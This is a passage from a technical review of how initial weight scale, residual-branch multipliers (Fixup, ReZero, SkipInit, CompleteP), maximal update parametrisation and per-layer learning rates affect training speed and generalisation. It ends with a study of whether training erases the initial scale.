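Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the network's scores, just as an output multiplier of 2 would, and can make training lazier. Large weights in the normalised layers may have a similar effect if the last layer starts at its usual size. If the normalised layers' weights start ten times larger, their directions change about a hundred times more slowly under SGD, while the last layer learns at its normal speed. The network might then fit the training data mostly by adjusting the last layer, while the hidden features stay nearly random. A higher learning rate for the normalised layers would correct the imbalance.

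### Residual connections and the saddle point

A residual network consists of blocks that compute

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

The first term is the skip connection, which passes the signal on unchanged, and $F_l$ is the residual branch, which contains the trainable weights. If the branches are linear and small, $F_l(h)=\varepsilon W_l h$, the whole network multiplies its input by

$$(I+\varepsilon W_L)\cdots(I+\varepsilon W_1) \approx I + \varepsilon\sum_{l=1}^{L} W_l,$$

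where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every signal unchanged. The end-to-end strength is close to one for every input pattern, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A chain of 100 single-unit blocks with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and every $W_l=1$ has a strength of 1.105. Without the skip connections its strength would be $10^{-300}$.

In a plain deep linear network, small initial weights cause the long wait at the saddle point because they make the product of the layers tiny. In the residual chain the product is about one, so every layer learns at full speed from the first step. For a target strength close to one, the earlier formula becomes

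$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} \approx L\,(s-u).$$

The learning rate has to fall as $1/L$ to keep training stable. This cancels the factor $L$, so the network covers half the distance to the target in about 0.7 time units at any depth. The chain still has a saddle point, but the trainable weights would have to cancel the skip connections to reach it. Hardt and Ma proved in 2016 that linear residual networks have no saddle points near the initialisation where all residual branches are zero. A target of the opposite sign can still be hard to reach, as in Shamir's chains.

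### Why the branches have to be small

In nonlinear networks, skip connections do not help much on their own. Under He and colleagues' rule, the output of a branch has about the same variance as its input and is uncorrelated with it. Adding the two therefore doubles the variance in each block, which multiplies it by about $10^{15}$ over fifty blocks.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, explain how normalisation prevents this. A normalised branch adds a variance of about one, whatever the size of its input. After $l$ blocks, the signal on the skip path has a variance of about $l$, and the next branch contributes a fraction of about $1/(l+1)$ of the total variance. The branch signal is then smaller than the skip signal by a factor of about $\sqrt l$, so most blocks in a deep network start close to the identity.

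To test whether this is why normalised networks train at great depth, De and Smith removed the normalisation and multiplied each branch by a trainable number, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tuned the learning rate for each depth. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, where $d$ is the number of blocks.

| Design | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
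|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| Multiplier starts at $1/\sqrt d$ | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Every block divided by $\sqrt2$ | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

Dividing every block's output by $\sqrt2$ keeps the variance of the signal constant, but the deep networks still trained badly or not at all. The division also shrinks the skip path by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per block, so after 50 blocks it carries about $3\times10^{-8}$ of the original input. The blocks therefore have to stay close to the identity as well as keep the signal at the right size.

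### Starting the branches at zero

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, chose the initial scale of the residual branches by analysing the first training step. The updates to different branches push the output in similar directions, so their effects add up. With $L$ branches, each should contribute only about $1/L$ of the total change. For a branch that is a chain of $m$ weights, the change is roughly proportional to the square of the product of all the weights except the smallest, so that product must be about $1/\sqrt L$.

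Fixup sets the last layer of every branch to zero and multiplies the other layers' standard weights by $L^{-1/(2m-2)}$. For $L = 100$ branches, the factor is 0.1 with $m = 2$ layers per branch and about 0.32 with $m = 3$. Fixup also sets the network's final layer to zero and adds a few trainable constants. Each branch has only one zero layer, so that layer does not delay training for long, which fits Rawal and DeWeese's result for plain networks. If all the layers of a branch started at zero, the branch would start exactly at its own saddle point. In a 110-layer network, starting the branch weights at a tenth of the recommended size slowed learning, and starting them at ten times that size made training fail.

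Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, independently proposed almost the same change as SkipInit. They multiply each branch by a factor $\alpha$ that starts at zero. They illustrate this with a chain of $L$ layers that multiplies its input by $(1+\alpha w)^L$. If $\alpha$ starts at 1 and $w$ is near 1, the output roughly doubles at every layer, and the learning rate has to shrink exponentially with depth. The learning rate only has to shrink as a power of the depth if $\alpha$ starts at 0.

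Fixup and ReZero can both train networks with 10,000 layers. On CIFAR-10, Fixup networks with up to 10,000 layers performed as well after one epoch as batch-normalised networks trained at the same learning rate. Mishkin and Matas's method, which sets each layer's output variance to one, failed at that learning rate beyond 100 layers. A fully connected ReZero network with 10,000 layers fitted its training set. A 32-layer ReZero network fitted CIFAR-10 between 7 and 15 times faster than a plain network, an ordinary residual network and one with layer normalisation.

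Bachlechner and colleagues also compared test errors. They added ReZero to four convolutional residual networks, kept their batch normalisation and trained them on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The last two columns give the number of epochs each network needed to reach 80% accuracy.

| Network | Error, standard (%) | Error, ReZero (%) | Epochs, standard | Epochs, ReZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
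| ResNet-56 | 6.27 | 6.58 | 20 | 15 |
| ResNet-110 | 6.24 | 5.93 | 23 | 14 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 6.38 | 5.43 | 26 | 12 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-50 | 5.37 | 4.80 | 26 | 17 |

All four networks learned faster with ReZero, and three of them also ended with a lower error. The standard networks might have done better with settings tuned for them, but nothing in the comparison suggests that the faster start reduced accuracy.

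On ImageNet, a 50-layer Fixup network had a lower training error than a batch-normalised one but a higher test error, 27.6% against 23.6%. Fixup's small initial branches probably did not cause this, although it resembles the conflict between speed and generalisation, since a network without normalisation that started from Glorot and Bengio's larger weights had a test error of 31.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute Fixup's higher test error to the lack of batch normalisation's regularising effect. When they trained on blended pairs of images, another form of regularisation, the Fixup network's test error fell to 24.0%, while the batch-normalised network's was 23.3%.

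De and Smith closed the gap on a similar network. With batches of 256 images, batch normalisation gave 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Fixup with dropout reached 75.8%, and SkipInit with dropout and added constant terms reached 75.6%. Normalisation kept an advantage with very large batches, which need high learning rates. With 4,096 images per batch, batch normalisation gave 74.9%, while SkipInit with dropout fell to 72.7%.

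### How branches should shrink with depth

A trainable multiplier can grow during training, but many designs fix the multiplier at $L^{-a}$. The exponent $a$ determines how much each branch can learn. The most studied values are $a=\tfrac12$ and $a=1$.

At the start of training, the outputs of independent random branches partly cancel, so $L$ contributions of size $L^{-a}$ add up to about $L^{1/2-a}$, as in a random walk. With $a=\tfrac12$ the total stays about the same size at any depth. With $a=1$ it shrinks towards zero as depth grows, so a very deep network starts close to the identity. In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) derived a stricter condition for ReLU branches, under which the sum of the multipliers must stay bounded as depth grows. This points to $a=1$ if the multipliers are equal. The condition is likely stricter because the output of a ReLU is never negative,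 so branches that end in one cannot cancel in the same way. When the condition holds, the signal strength does not fluctuate wildly from layer to layer, even in narrow networks. Plain networks need a width roughly proportional to their depth to achieve the same stability.

Training changes the branches in a coordinated way, so these changes add up without cancelling. Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026), in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*, use this to estimate how far the weights move. If the weights in each branch change by $\Delta$, the output changes by about $L\cdot L^{-a}\Delta$. For a change of order one,

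$$\Delta \approx L^{a-1}.$$

With $a=\tfrac12$ and 10,000 branches, the weights in each branch move by only about 0.01, and this movement shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper. Each branch is then approximately linear in its own weights, because the second-order effects add up to only $L\cdot L^{-a}\Delta^2 \approx L^{a-1}$. With $a=1$, the weights move by order one, and each branch can learn substantially new features.

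Chizat (2026), whose work Benning and colleagues summarise, proved that branches become linear in this sense for multipliers between $1/\sqrt L$ and $1/L$, and expects the same at $1/\sqrt L$ itself. This is milder than ordinary lazy training, because small changes in each branch can accumulate over many layers and alter the hidden features considerably.

The strongest experimental case for $a=1$ comes from language models. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, which are also residual networks, at depths from 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed the same at every depth only with $a=1$. With $a=\tfrac12$ or no depth scaling, the best settings for two layers were no longer the best for deeper models, and extra layers did not consistently reduce the loss.

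They call the full set of rules CompleteP. Besides the $1/L$ multiplier, it adjusts the optimiser's settings to the model's width and depth. "Complete" refers to their requirement that the features in every layer depend nonlinearly on the weights of that layer and of all earlier ones. Only $a=1$ meets this requirement. At 1.9 billion parameters, when each model had its best shape, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than a method that adjusts only for width. For models with 179 layers, it needed 34.4% less.

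These savings show that richer training need not be slower in a deep residual network. But Dey and colleagues used 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter in these runs, so they did not test generalisation from limited data. The learning rate also affected their results much less than in shorter runs, although $a=1$ still gave the lowest loss.

Benning and colleagues consider the evidence between the two multipliers inconclusive, partly because an earlier study found slightly better results with $1/\sqrt L$. In their theory, the largest workable multiplier depends on how the initial weights of different layers are correlated. It is $1/\sqrt L$ if the weights are independent and $1/L$ if they are identical in every layer. If the correlation between two layers falls as the inverse square root of their distance, it is $L^{-3/4}$, or about 0.006 for 1,000 layers. They proved that smaller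 multipliers make the untrained network approach the identity, but only conjecture that larger ones make its signals explode.

They also trained 1,000-layer networks on handwritten digits for ten epochs. Most failures occurred with multipliers above the critical size, and much smaller multipliers often worked well. However, the boundary between success and failure followed neither the critical multiplier nor a fixed power of the depth, so the experiment could not show which scaling is better.

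### Where the conflict goes

In a linear residual network, skip connections remove the slow start but not the harm from frozen directions. The untrained network has an end-to-end strength of one, so it also passes on patterns that never occur in the training data. If the last layer starts with random weights of variance $\sigma_0^2$, it turns these patterns into random outputs, which training does not correct. With one output, residual branches that start at zero, and $\alpha$ examples per input component, the extra error is $\sigma_0^2(1-\alpha)$, the same as in Advani and Saxe's shallow student.

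The remedy is to start the last layer at zero as well. Its gradient is then a sum of the training inputs, multiplied by their errors, so it begins to learn at once and the small start adds almost no training time. Every later update stays within the directions that the training inputs span, and the network's response to all other directions remains exactly zero. The trained network is the same linear function that a shallow student starting from zero would find. In this model, at least, a network of any depth can learn quickly and generalise as well as the best shallow start allows.

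That guarantee does not hold for nonlinear networks. The weights inside a ReZero or SkipInit branch start at their ordinary random size, and training may leave parts of them unchanged. As the multiplier grows from zero, it amplifies those parts along with the useful ones. Starting the inner weights much smaller would bring back the slow start within each branch. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results show no obvious harm from the amplification, but those experiments used the full training sets, and Advani and Saxe predict the greatest harm when examples are scarce.

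## Setting scale and learning rate layer by layer

Matching the learning rate to the scale of the initial weights removes some of the slow start that small weights cause, because rescaling the weights, the output or the learning rate can have exactly the same effect.

### Three settings, two degrees of freedom

Yeom and colleagues prove this for networks with $L$ layers, no bias terms and linear or ReLU units. Multiplying all the initial weights by $\alpha$ has exactly the same effect on training as keeping the original weights and multiplying the output by $\alpha^L$, provided that the learning rates differ by a factor of $\alpha^2$.

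| | Initial weights | Output multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled weights | $\alpha W$ | $1$ | $\alpha^2\eta$ |
| Rescaled output | $W$ | $\alpha^L$ | $\eta$ |

The two networks start with the same output. As before, rescaling the first network's weights multiplies its output's slopes by $\alpha^{L-1}$, while the second network's output multiplier scales them by $\alpha^L$, so the first network's gradient is $1/\alpha$ times the second's. With a learning rate of $\alpha^2\eta$, the first network's step is $\alpha$ times the second's. Its weights therefore remain exactly $\alpha$ times the second network's after this step and, by the same argument, after every later one.

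For example, a four-layer network with initial weights a tenth of the usual size and a learning rate of 0.01 trains the same way as one with the usual initial weights, an output divided by 10,000 and a learning rate of 1. Dividing the output by 10,000 but keeping the learning rate at 0.01 has the same effect as making the initial weights ten times smaller and the learning rate a hundred times lower.

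The rule fails for tanh units, whose output is not proportional to their input, and for layers followed by normalisation. With Adam, the length of a step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the factor is $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$.

### How high the learning rate can go

A chain of four weights shows how much of the delay comes from the learning rate. The target is 1, all the weights start at 0.1, and we subtract the initial output. The waiting-time formula gives a wait of about 50 time units, which we divide by the learning rate to get the number of steps. At the solution, every weight is close to 1 and the curvature of the error is 4, so any learning rate below 0.5 is stable. With a rate of 0.25, the wait is about 200 steps.

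Suppose the same experiment includes a chain whose weights start at 2. Its curvature is about 280, so its learning rate has to stay below 0.007. If both chains train at 0.005, the one with small weights needs 10,000 steps, 50 times as many as at its own best rate.

No constant learning rate can remove most of the remaining 200 steps. As in the chain of two weights, a rate that matches the initial kernel would be too high later, here by a factor of about a million. A small-weight chain reaches the same solution wherever it starts, and that solution sets the same upper limit on the learning rate.

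Changing the learning rate during training can avoid this limit. In the chain, a first step with a learning rate of 900 would move all four weights from 0.1 to 1, but then the rate would have to drop below 0.5. In a real network, nobody knows the right size for this step in advance, and different parts of the network may need steps of different sizes.

### Training curves from lazy to very rich

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) measured these limits in real networks in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*. They subtracted each network's initial output from its current output and divided the result by a constant $\gamma$, so a large $\gamma$ makes training rich. They tried a wide range of learning rates for values of $\gamma$ from 0.00001 to 100,000 on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks and on vision transformers. They used much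 larger versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a third image set whose pictures were strongly and randomly altered, so that a network hardly ever saw the same image twice.

The best learning rate for SGD followed two laws:

$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto \begin{cases}\gamma^2 & \gamma \ll 1\ \text{(lazy)}\\ \gamma^{2/L} & \gamma \gg 1\ \text{(very rich)}.\end{cases}$$

In lazy training, the kernel is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$ and stays constant, so the largest stable rate is proportional to $\gamma^2$. The second law follows from the equivalence above between dividing the output by $\gamma$ and multiplying each layer's weights by $\alpha = \gamma^{-1/L}$. The largest stable rate for small weights does not depend on their starting values. Dividing it by $\alpha^2$ converts it to the rate for the network whose output is divided by $\gamma$, which is therefore proportional to $\gamma^{2/L}$.

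With more than two layers, the initial wait is about $\gamma/\eta$ steps, so it grows as $\gamma$ if the learning rate is fixed, but only as $\gamma^{1-2/L}$ at the best rate. For $\gamma = 10{,}000$ and four layers, these factors are 10,000 and 100. Adjusting the learning rate helps less in deeper networks, because it shortens the wait by a factor of $\gamma^{2/L}$, which approaches one as $L$ grows.

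To finish the wait within $T$ steps, the learning rate must be at least about $\gamma/T$, while stability limits it to about $\gamma^{2/L}$. Both conditions can hold only if $\gamma$ is below about $T^{L/(L-2)}$. The table gives this limit for 10,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, along with the equivalent reduction in each layer's weights.

| Layers | Largest usable $\gamma$ | Smallest usable weight factor |
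|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically unlimited | practically unlimited |
| 3 | $10^{12}$ | 0.0001 |
| 4 | $10^{8}$ | 0.01 |
| 10 | $10^{5}$ | 0.32 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.83 |

In a plain 50-layer network, reducing the weights of every layer by more than about 17% would thus use up the whole budget. Atanasov and colleagues saw the usable range shrink similarly when they deepened fully connected networks from two layers to four. In residual networks with branches divided by the square root of the depth, the best learning rates followed similar laws at every depth they tried.

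At large $\gamma$, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several stages. During the flat period, the last hidden layer was already adapting to the task, an effect called silent alignment. The early parts of the loss curves for different values of $\gamma$ coincided when plotted against $\eta t/\gamma$ instead of the step number $t$.

After the drop, networks with different large values of $\gamma$ reached similar losses and made similar predictions. Given enough time, they were at least as accurate as networks with $\gamma=1$, but increasing $\gamma$ beyond some point helped little. If training stopped too early, an intermediate $\gamma$ looked best only because networks with larger $\gamma$ had not finished learning.

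Rich training can also be faster once the wait is over. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives, in a solvable model, that the error falls as a steeper power of time in rich training than in lazy training on hard tasks, but as the same power on easier ones.

All of this concerns training on practically unlimited data. Yeom and colleagues found that too much richness can reduce test accuracy when the training set is limited. Atanasov and colleagues' experiments therefore show how long rich training takes, but not whether it generalises better from few examples.

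### A different optimiser

Adam largely avoids the long wait near the saddle point at zero. Atanasov and colleagues analysed a simplified version, SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the chain of four weights, steps of 0.01 take the weights from 0.1 to 1 in 90 steps and from 0.001 to 1 in about 100. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 would need about two million steps when starting from 0.001.

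For SignSGD, the smallest useful learning rate and the largest workable one both grow as $\gamma^{1/L}$ in very rich training, so the usable range stays open at every depth. Atanasov and colleagues therefore suggest Adam for further study of very rich networks. They also note that silent alignment does not occur with these optimisers, because the network leaves the saddle point at once. Training with Adam could therefore produce different features from those learned during gradient descent's long period near the saddle point, and their analysis does not show which features generalise better from limited data.

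### Layers that learn at different speeds

So far, all the layers have had weights of the same relative size. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, studied what happens when they do not. Their minimal model is a single linear unit,

$$f(x) = a\,(w\cdot x),$$

where $w$ is a list of first-layer weights and $a$ is one output weight. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$, and the gradient for $a$ depends on $w$. A large $a$ and a small $w$ therefore make the first layer learn faster, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream start. A small $a$ and a large $w$ make the output layer learn faster, which they call a downstream start.

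With separate learning rates $\eta_w$ and $\eta_a$, the conserved difference between the layers becomes

$$\delta = \eta_w a^2 - \eta_a \|w\|^2.$$

It is positive for an upstream start, negative for a downstream one and zero for a balanced one. Either changing the weights or raising the first layer's learning rate can make a start upstream.

The size of the product $aw$ determines how strongly the unit responds, and its direction determines what the unit responds to. The table compares three initialisations, all with an initial size of 0.01, both learning rates equal to 1, and the same pull from the data.

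| Start | $a$ | Length of $w$ | Speed of growth | Speed of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

From the upstream start, the unit quickly turns towards the right direction and then grows. From the balanced start, it also turns before it grows, but does both slowly. From the downstream start, it quickly fits what it can in its initial direction and then turns slowly.

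Fast turning does not count as feature learning in a linear network. The unit's kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \eta_w a^2\,(x\cdot x') + \eta_a\,(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x').$$

If $a$ is large enough, the first term dominates and hardly changes while $w$ turns, so training is lazy. Kunin and colleagues extended the analysis to wider linear networks. If the hidden layer is wide enough, a large imbalance between layers in either direction makes training lazy, while balanced layers make it rich. Rapid feature learning in linear networks therefore requires all layers to learn at similar speeds.

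A lazy upstream start can still generalise well when the main danger is leftover initial weights. In the earlier network $\hat y = u(z_1x_1+z_2x_2)$, $x_2$ is always zero during training, so $z_2$ stays frozen at its initial value. With all three weights starting at 0.1, the network took 2.3 time units to reach half learning, and its unwanted response to $x_2$ grew to 0.1. If $u$ starts at 1 and the other two weights at 0.01, the initial output is the same, but half learning takes about 0.6 units and the unwanted response ends at only 0.013. The large output weight speeds up learning and grows little itself, so the response to $x_2$ also grows little. In this network, choosing each layer's scale separately improves both speed and generalisation.

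### Why ReLU networks differ

In a ReLU network, the direction of a unit's weights also determines which inputs activate it. When that direction changes, the unit switches on for some inputs and off for others, which changes the kernel. An upstream start can therefore produce rich training quickly, even though the weights move only a short distance. From a downstream start, the weights barely change direction at first, so the network initially fits the data with nearly fixed features.

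A deep network with only one small layer avoids the long wait, but it was unclear whether it would keep the benefits of small weights. The analysis by Kunin and colleagues suggests that in ReLU networks, a small first layer encourages feature learning, whereas a small last layer discourages it.

Setting the last layer to zero is an extreme downstream start. Atanasov and colleagues warn that it is not a substitute for subtracting the initial output. In the lazy limit, a network with a zero last layer learns only through that layer, using fixed hidden features, so its kernel is much more limited than if every layer contributed.

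To test upstream starts, Kunin and colleagues repeated Chizat and colleagues' teacher-student experiment with two-layer ReLU networks. Test loss was lowest with a small overall scale and an upstream start. In further experiments, they divided the first layer's initial weights by a constant. If the network had no normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's weights by the same constant to preserve the initial function.

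- In convolutional image classifiers, making the first layer learn faster brought its filters closer to edge detectors, which are easy to interpret. Making it learn more slowly had the opposite effect.
- On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, where small features combine into larger ones that determine the label, upstream starts reduced the number of examples a network needed.
- In a one-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, smaller initial weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, greatly shortened the time to grokking. The embedding contained less than 6% of the network's weights.

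The experiment on hierarchical data is the closest to Advani and Saxe's question, because it measures generalisation from a limited number of examples. The grokking result shows that a network can generalise soon without starting with small weights everywhere. However, the theory for nonlinear networks covers only two layers and infinitely small steps. In ordinary training, the noise and finite step size of SGD change $\delta$, which the theory treats as constant.

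### Maximal update parametrisation

In very wide networks, the right scale for each layer depends on the width. Suppose that a hidden layer has $n$ units, each with a typical value of about one, and receives input from another layer of the same width. Let $v_i$ be the weight from unit $i$ to the output. A gradient step moves all $n$ incoming weights of unit $i$ in a coordinated way, so the unit's value changes by about $\eta n v_i$. The output then changes by about

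$$\eta n\sum_i v_i^2.$$

Under the standard rule, $v_i$ is about $1/\sqrt n$ and the sum is about one. The learning rate must therefore be about $1/n$ to keep the output from exploding, and each unit's value changes by only about $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 units, this change is about 0.01, so training is lazy.

If $v_i$ starts at about $1/n$ instead, the sum is about $1/n$. A learning rate that does not depend on the width then changes both the output and the hidden units by useful amounts. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a complete set of rules called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. The table shows how the SGD settings depend on the width, leaving out constants.

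| Layer | Initial weight, standard | Initial weight, μP | Largest rate, standard | Rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | constant | constant | $1/n$ | $n$ |
| Hidden | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | constant |
| Output | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The first layer needs a much higher learning rate because it has a fixed number of inputs, so fewer weight changes add up in each unit. Only the output layer starts with smaller weights than usual. The hidden layers keep weights that preserve the signal, which avoids the long delay in training that small weights in every layer would cause. The initial output is also small, about $1/\sqrt n$, so a very wide network has little random output to unlearn.

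Yang and Hu proved that, in the limit of infinite width, every stable parametrisation of this kind that learns anything either changes the network's features or trains it lazily, but not both. The standard parametrisation is lazy in this limit, though networks of finite width can still learn features under it. In a test on CIFAR-10, the largest workable learning rate fell as $1/n$ under the standard parametrisation and stayed constant under μP. Yang and Hu also computed the infinitely wide μP network on two tasks that depend on feature learning: learning word meanings from text, and recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. It outperformed both the lazy limit and networks of finite width. The finite networks came closer to its performance as they became wider.

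The same parametrisation can be written in several ways. One can store weights that are $n^\theta$ times larger, multiply them by $n^{-\theta}$ whenever the network uses them, and multiply the learning rate by $n^{2\theta}$. The learning rate follows the same square law as in the equivalence above. *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2022) uses this rescaling to show that its parametrisation, which looks quite different from μP, computes the same functions as μP throughout training.

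### When every layer is small

*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) examines networks in which every layer after the first starts with weights of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the network's width. With four or more layers and constant learning rates, an infinitely wide network of this kind either stays at its initial function forever or explodes. This is a form of the saddle-point problem that gets worse as width increases.

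Their remedy is the large first step from the chain example. They proved that a learning rate that grows as a power of the width, used only for the first step, frees the network to learn features. The network then trains like a μP network whose hidden layers have had their initial random weights subtracted after the first step. Feature learning therefore does not always require a slow start from very small weights.

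Other ways to get a stuck network learning worked less well. Giving the random weights a nonzero average makes all the weights in a hidden layer receive the same update in the limit, so the layer cannot learn varied features. Using larger constant terms makes the network's updates depend only weakly on the input. Hajjar and colleagues found that both problems harmed learning in practice. Yang and Hu also report that the ordinary random hidden weights, which μP keeps, were crucial to good performance.

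### Transferring the learning rate to wider networks

Because μP keeps the size of the updates stable, people can tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that this works, for deep linear networks in which gradient descent trains only the hidden layers. Under μP, the learning rate that gives the lowest training loss after any fixed number of steps approaches a positive constant as the width grows, provided the limiting loss has a single best rate. Under the standard rule, the best rate for the first step falls to zero.

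For one step on $m$ examples, the limit is

$$\eta_\infty = \frac{m}{L}\,\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\|Ky\|^2},$$

where $L$ is the number of trained layers, $y$ the list of right answers and $K$ the matrix of similarities between inputs. With a single example whose components have a typical size of one, this is $1/L$, or 0.1 for ten trained layers. So μP removes the dependence on width but not the one on depth, for which one needs additional rules such as CompleteP.

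Hayou also trained ReLU networks with Adam at depths of 3, 9 and 27, and the best learning rate again changed little with width. In longer runs, the range of nearly optimal rates widened, which makes exact tuning less important. These results show that wide networks can learn at a predictable speed, but they cover only training loss, not generalisation.

Later work adapts the rules to other settings. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that with Adam, the learning rate of the hidden layers has to fall as $1/n$, because Adam removes the dependence on gradient size that SGD's rule relies on. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with parallel paths, whose layers may change by different amounts. It chooses the learning rate so that the average change across the network has a fixed size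 on the first step. However, according to research that *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) summarises, the transfer works mainly early in training, and longer runs also require adjustments to weight decay.

### How much richness a fast network can afford

Maximal update parametrisation keeps the richness of training stable as the width changes, but the constant $\gamma$, which sets how rich training is, must still be chosen. In a five-layer convolutional network, Yeom and colleagues found that the best output multiplier followed a predictable law as they varied the width and the number of training examples, so small experiments may help to choose the multiplier for larger ones.

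A moderate increase in richness is practical even at great depth. The best multiplier in one of their image experiments was $1/16$, or $\gamma=16$. In a plain 50-layer chain with a well-chosen learning rate, the initial wait would be about 14 times longer under the law $\gamma^{1-2/L}$. This is only a rough guide, because their image classifiers had normalisation layers, which behave differently from the chain. If a task needs $\gamma$ to be a million, the same law gives a factor of about 600,000, which is infeasible for gradient descent at a constant rate.

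Speed and richness are therefore only partly independent. Adjusting the learning rate removes an artificial delay. Uneven layers, a large first step or Adam can shorten the real delay, but they also change the path of training and may change which features the network learns. The evidence that they preserve good generalisation comes mainly from shallow networks. For plain networks with dozens of layers and few training examples, the experiments above show that fast training is possible, but not that it gives the same test error as a slow start from small weights.

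## Whether training erases the initial scale

The initial scale can lower test accuracy only if the trained network still depends on it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured this dependence in image classifiers under different optimisers and settings. Their measure, initialisation memory, is the gap between the highest and lowest average test accuracy when only the initialisation scale changes.

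### Twenty-five scales and five optimisers

They trained a nine-layer residual network with batch normalisation on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. A layer with $n$ inputs started with random weights of standard deviation $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$, and $\sigma_w$ took 25 values from 0.1 to 2.5. The standard He initialisation corresponds to a $\sigma_w$ of about 1.4. The optimisers were plain SGD, SGD with momentum (which adds a running sum of past gradients to each step), Adam, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix roughly orthogonal. They used five batch sizes and trained each combination of settings with ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 networks.

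Every run lasted 300 epochs and used no data augmentation. The learning rate started at 0.001 and gradually fell. The plain SGD runs used no weight decay. For each network, Das and colleagues report the test accuracy at the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, test accuracy was 85.0% at $\sigma_w=0.1$, 67.5% at 1 and 58.6% at 2.5. Average training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale, so the networks with large initial weights fitted the training data but generalised badly. Initialisation memory was 26.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

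The networks with large initial weights were slower to train as well as less accurate, so speed and accuracy did not conflict here. Under plain SGD, the networks took 11 epochs to reach 99.5% training accuracy from the smallest weights and 79 from the largest. (Another table in the same paper gives 13 and 222 epochs.) The effective learning rate explains the slower training, since weights 25 times larger make SGD 625 times slower in a normalised layer. It may also explain the poor accuracy, if the networks fitted the images mainly through the unnormalised last layer. Das and colleagues did not test this explanation.

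Momentum removed most of the difference in speed but little of the difference in accuracy. With batches of 128, these networks fitted the data in 8 epochs from the smallest weights, with a validation accuracy of 88%, and in 12 epochs from the largest, with an accuracy of 63%. Adam did much better from the largest weights, fitting the data in about 15 epochs and reaching a validation accuracy of 85%, about the same as plain SGD from the smallest weights. Adam's validation accuracy rose by five points after it had fitted the training images, while plain SGD's hardly changed.

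### Settings that remove the dependence

Das and colleagues chose the low learning rate to make any dependence on the initial weights easy to see, so they also tested whether more time or better settings would let SGD remove it. Longer training did not remove it. After 5,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, initialisation memory with batches of 16 was still 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. With batches of 128, it was about 26 points after 5,000 epochs. This test used a single random seed, but it is consistent with the calculation by Moroshko and colleagues, in which a network with large initial weights leaves the lazy regime only at extremely low training losses.

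Changing the learning rate and adding an L2 penalty worked much better. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for plain SGD with batches of 128.

| Learning rate | L2 penalty | $\sigma_w=0.1$ | $\sigma_w=1$ | $\sigma_w=2.5$ | Initialisation memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 85.0 | 67.5 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 85.3 | 72.5 | 66.8 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 23.8 |
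| 0.01 | 0.001 | 88.4 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 0.9 |

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.005, even the largest initial weights gave 88.2%, slightly better than the smallest weights achieved in the original setting. Weight decay and larger steps can therefore replace small initial weights here. Many of these figures come from one seed, but the main differences are far larger than the variation between seeds in the settings run with ten seeds.

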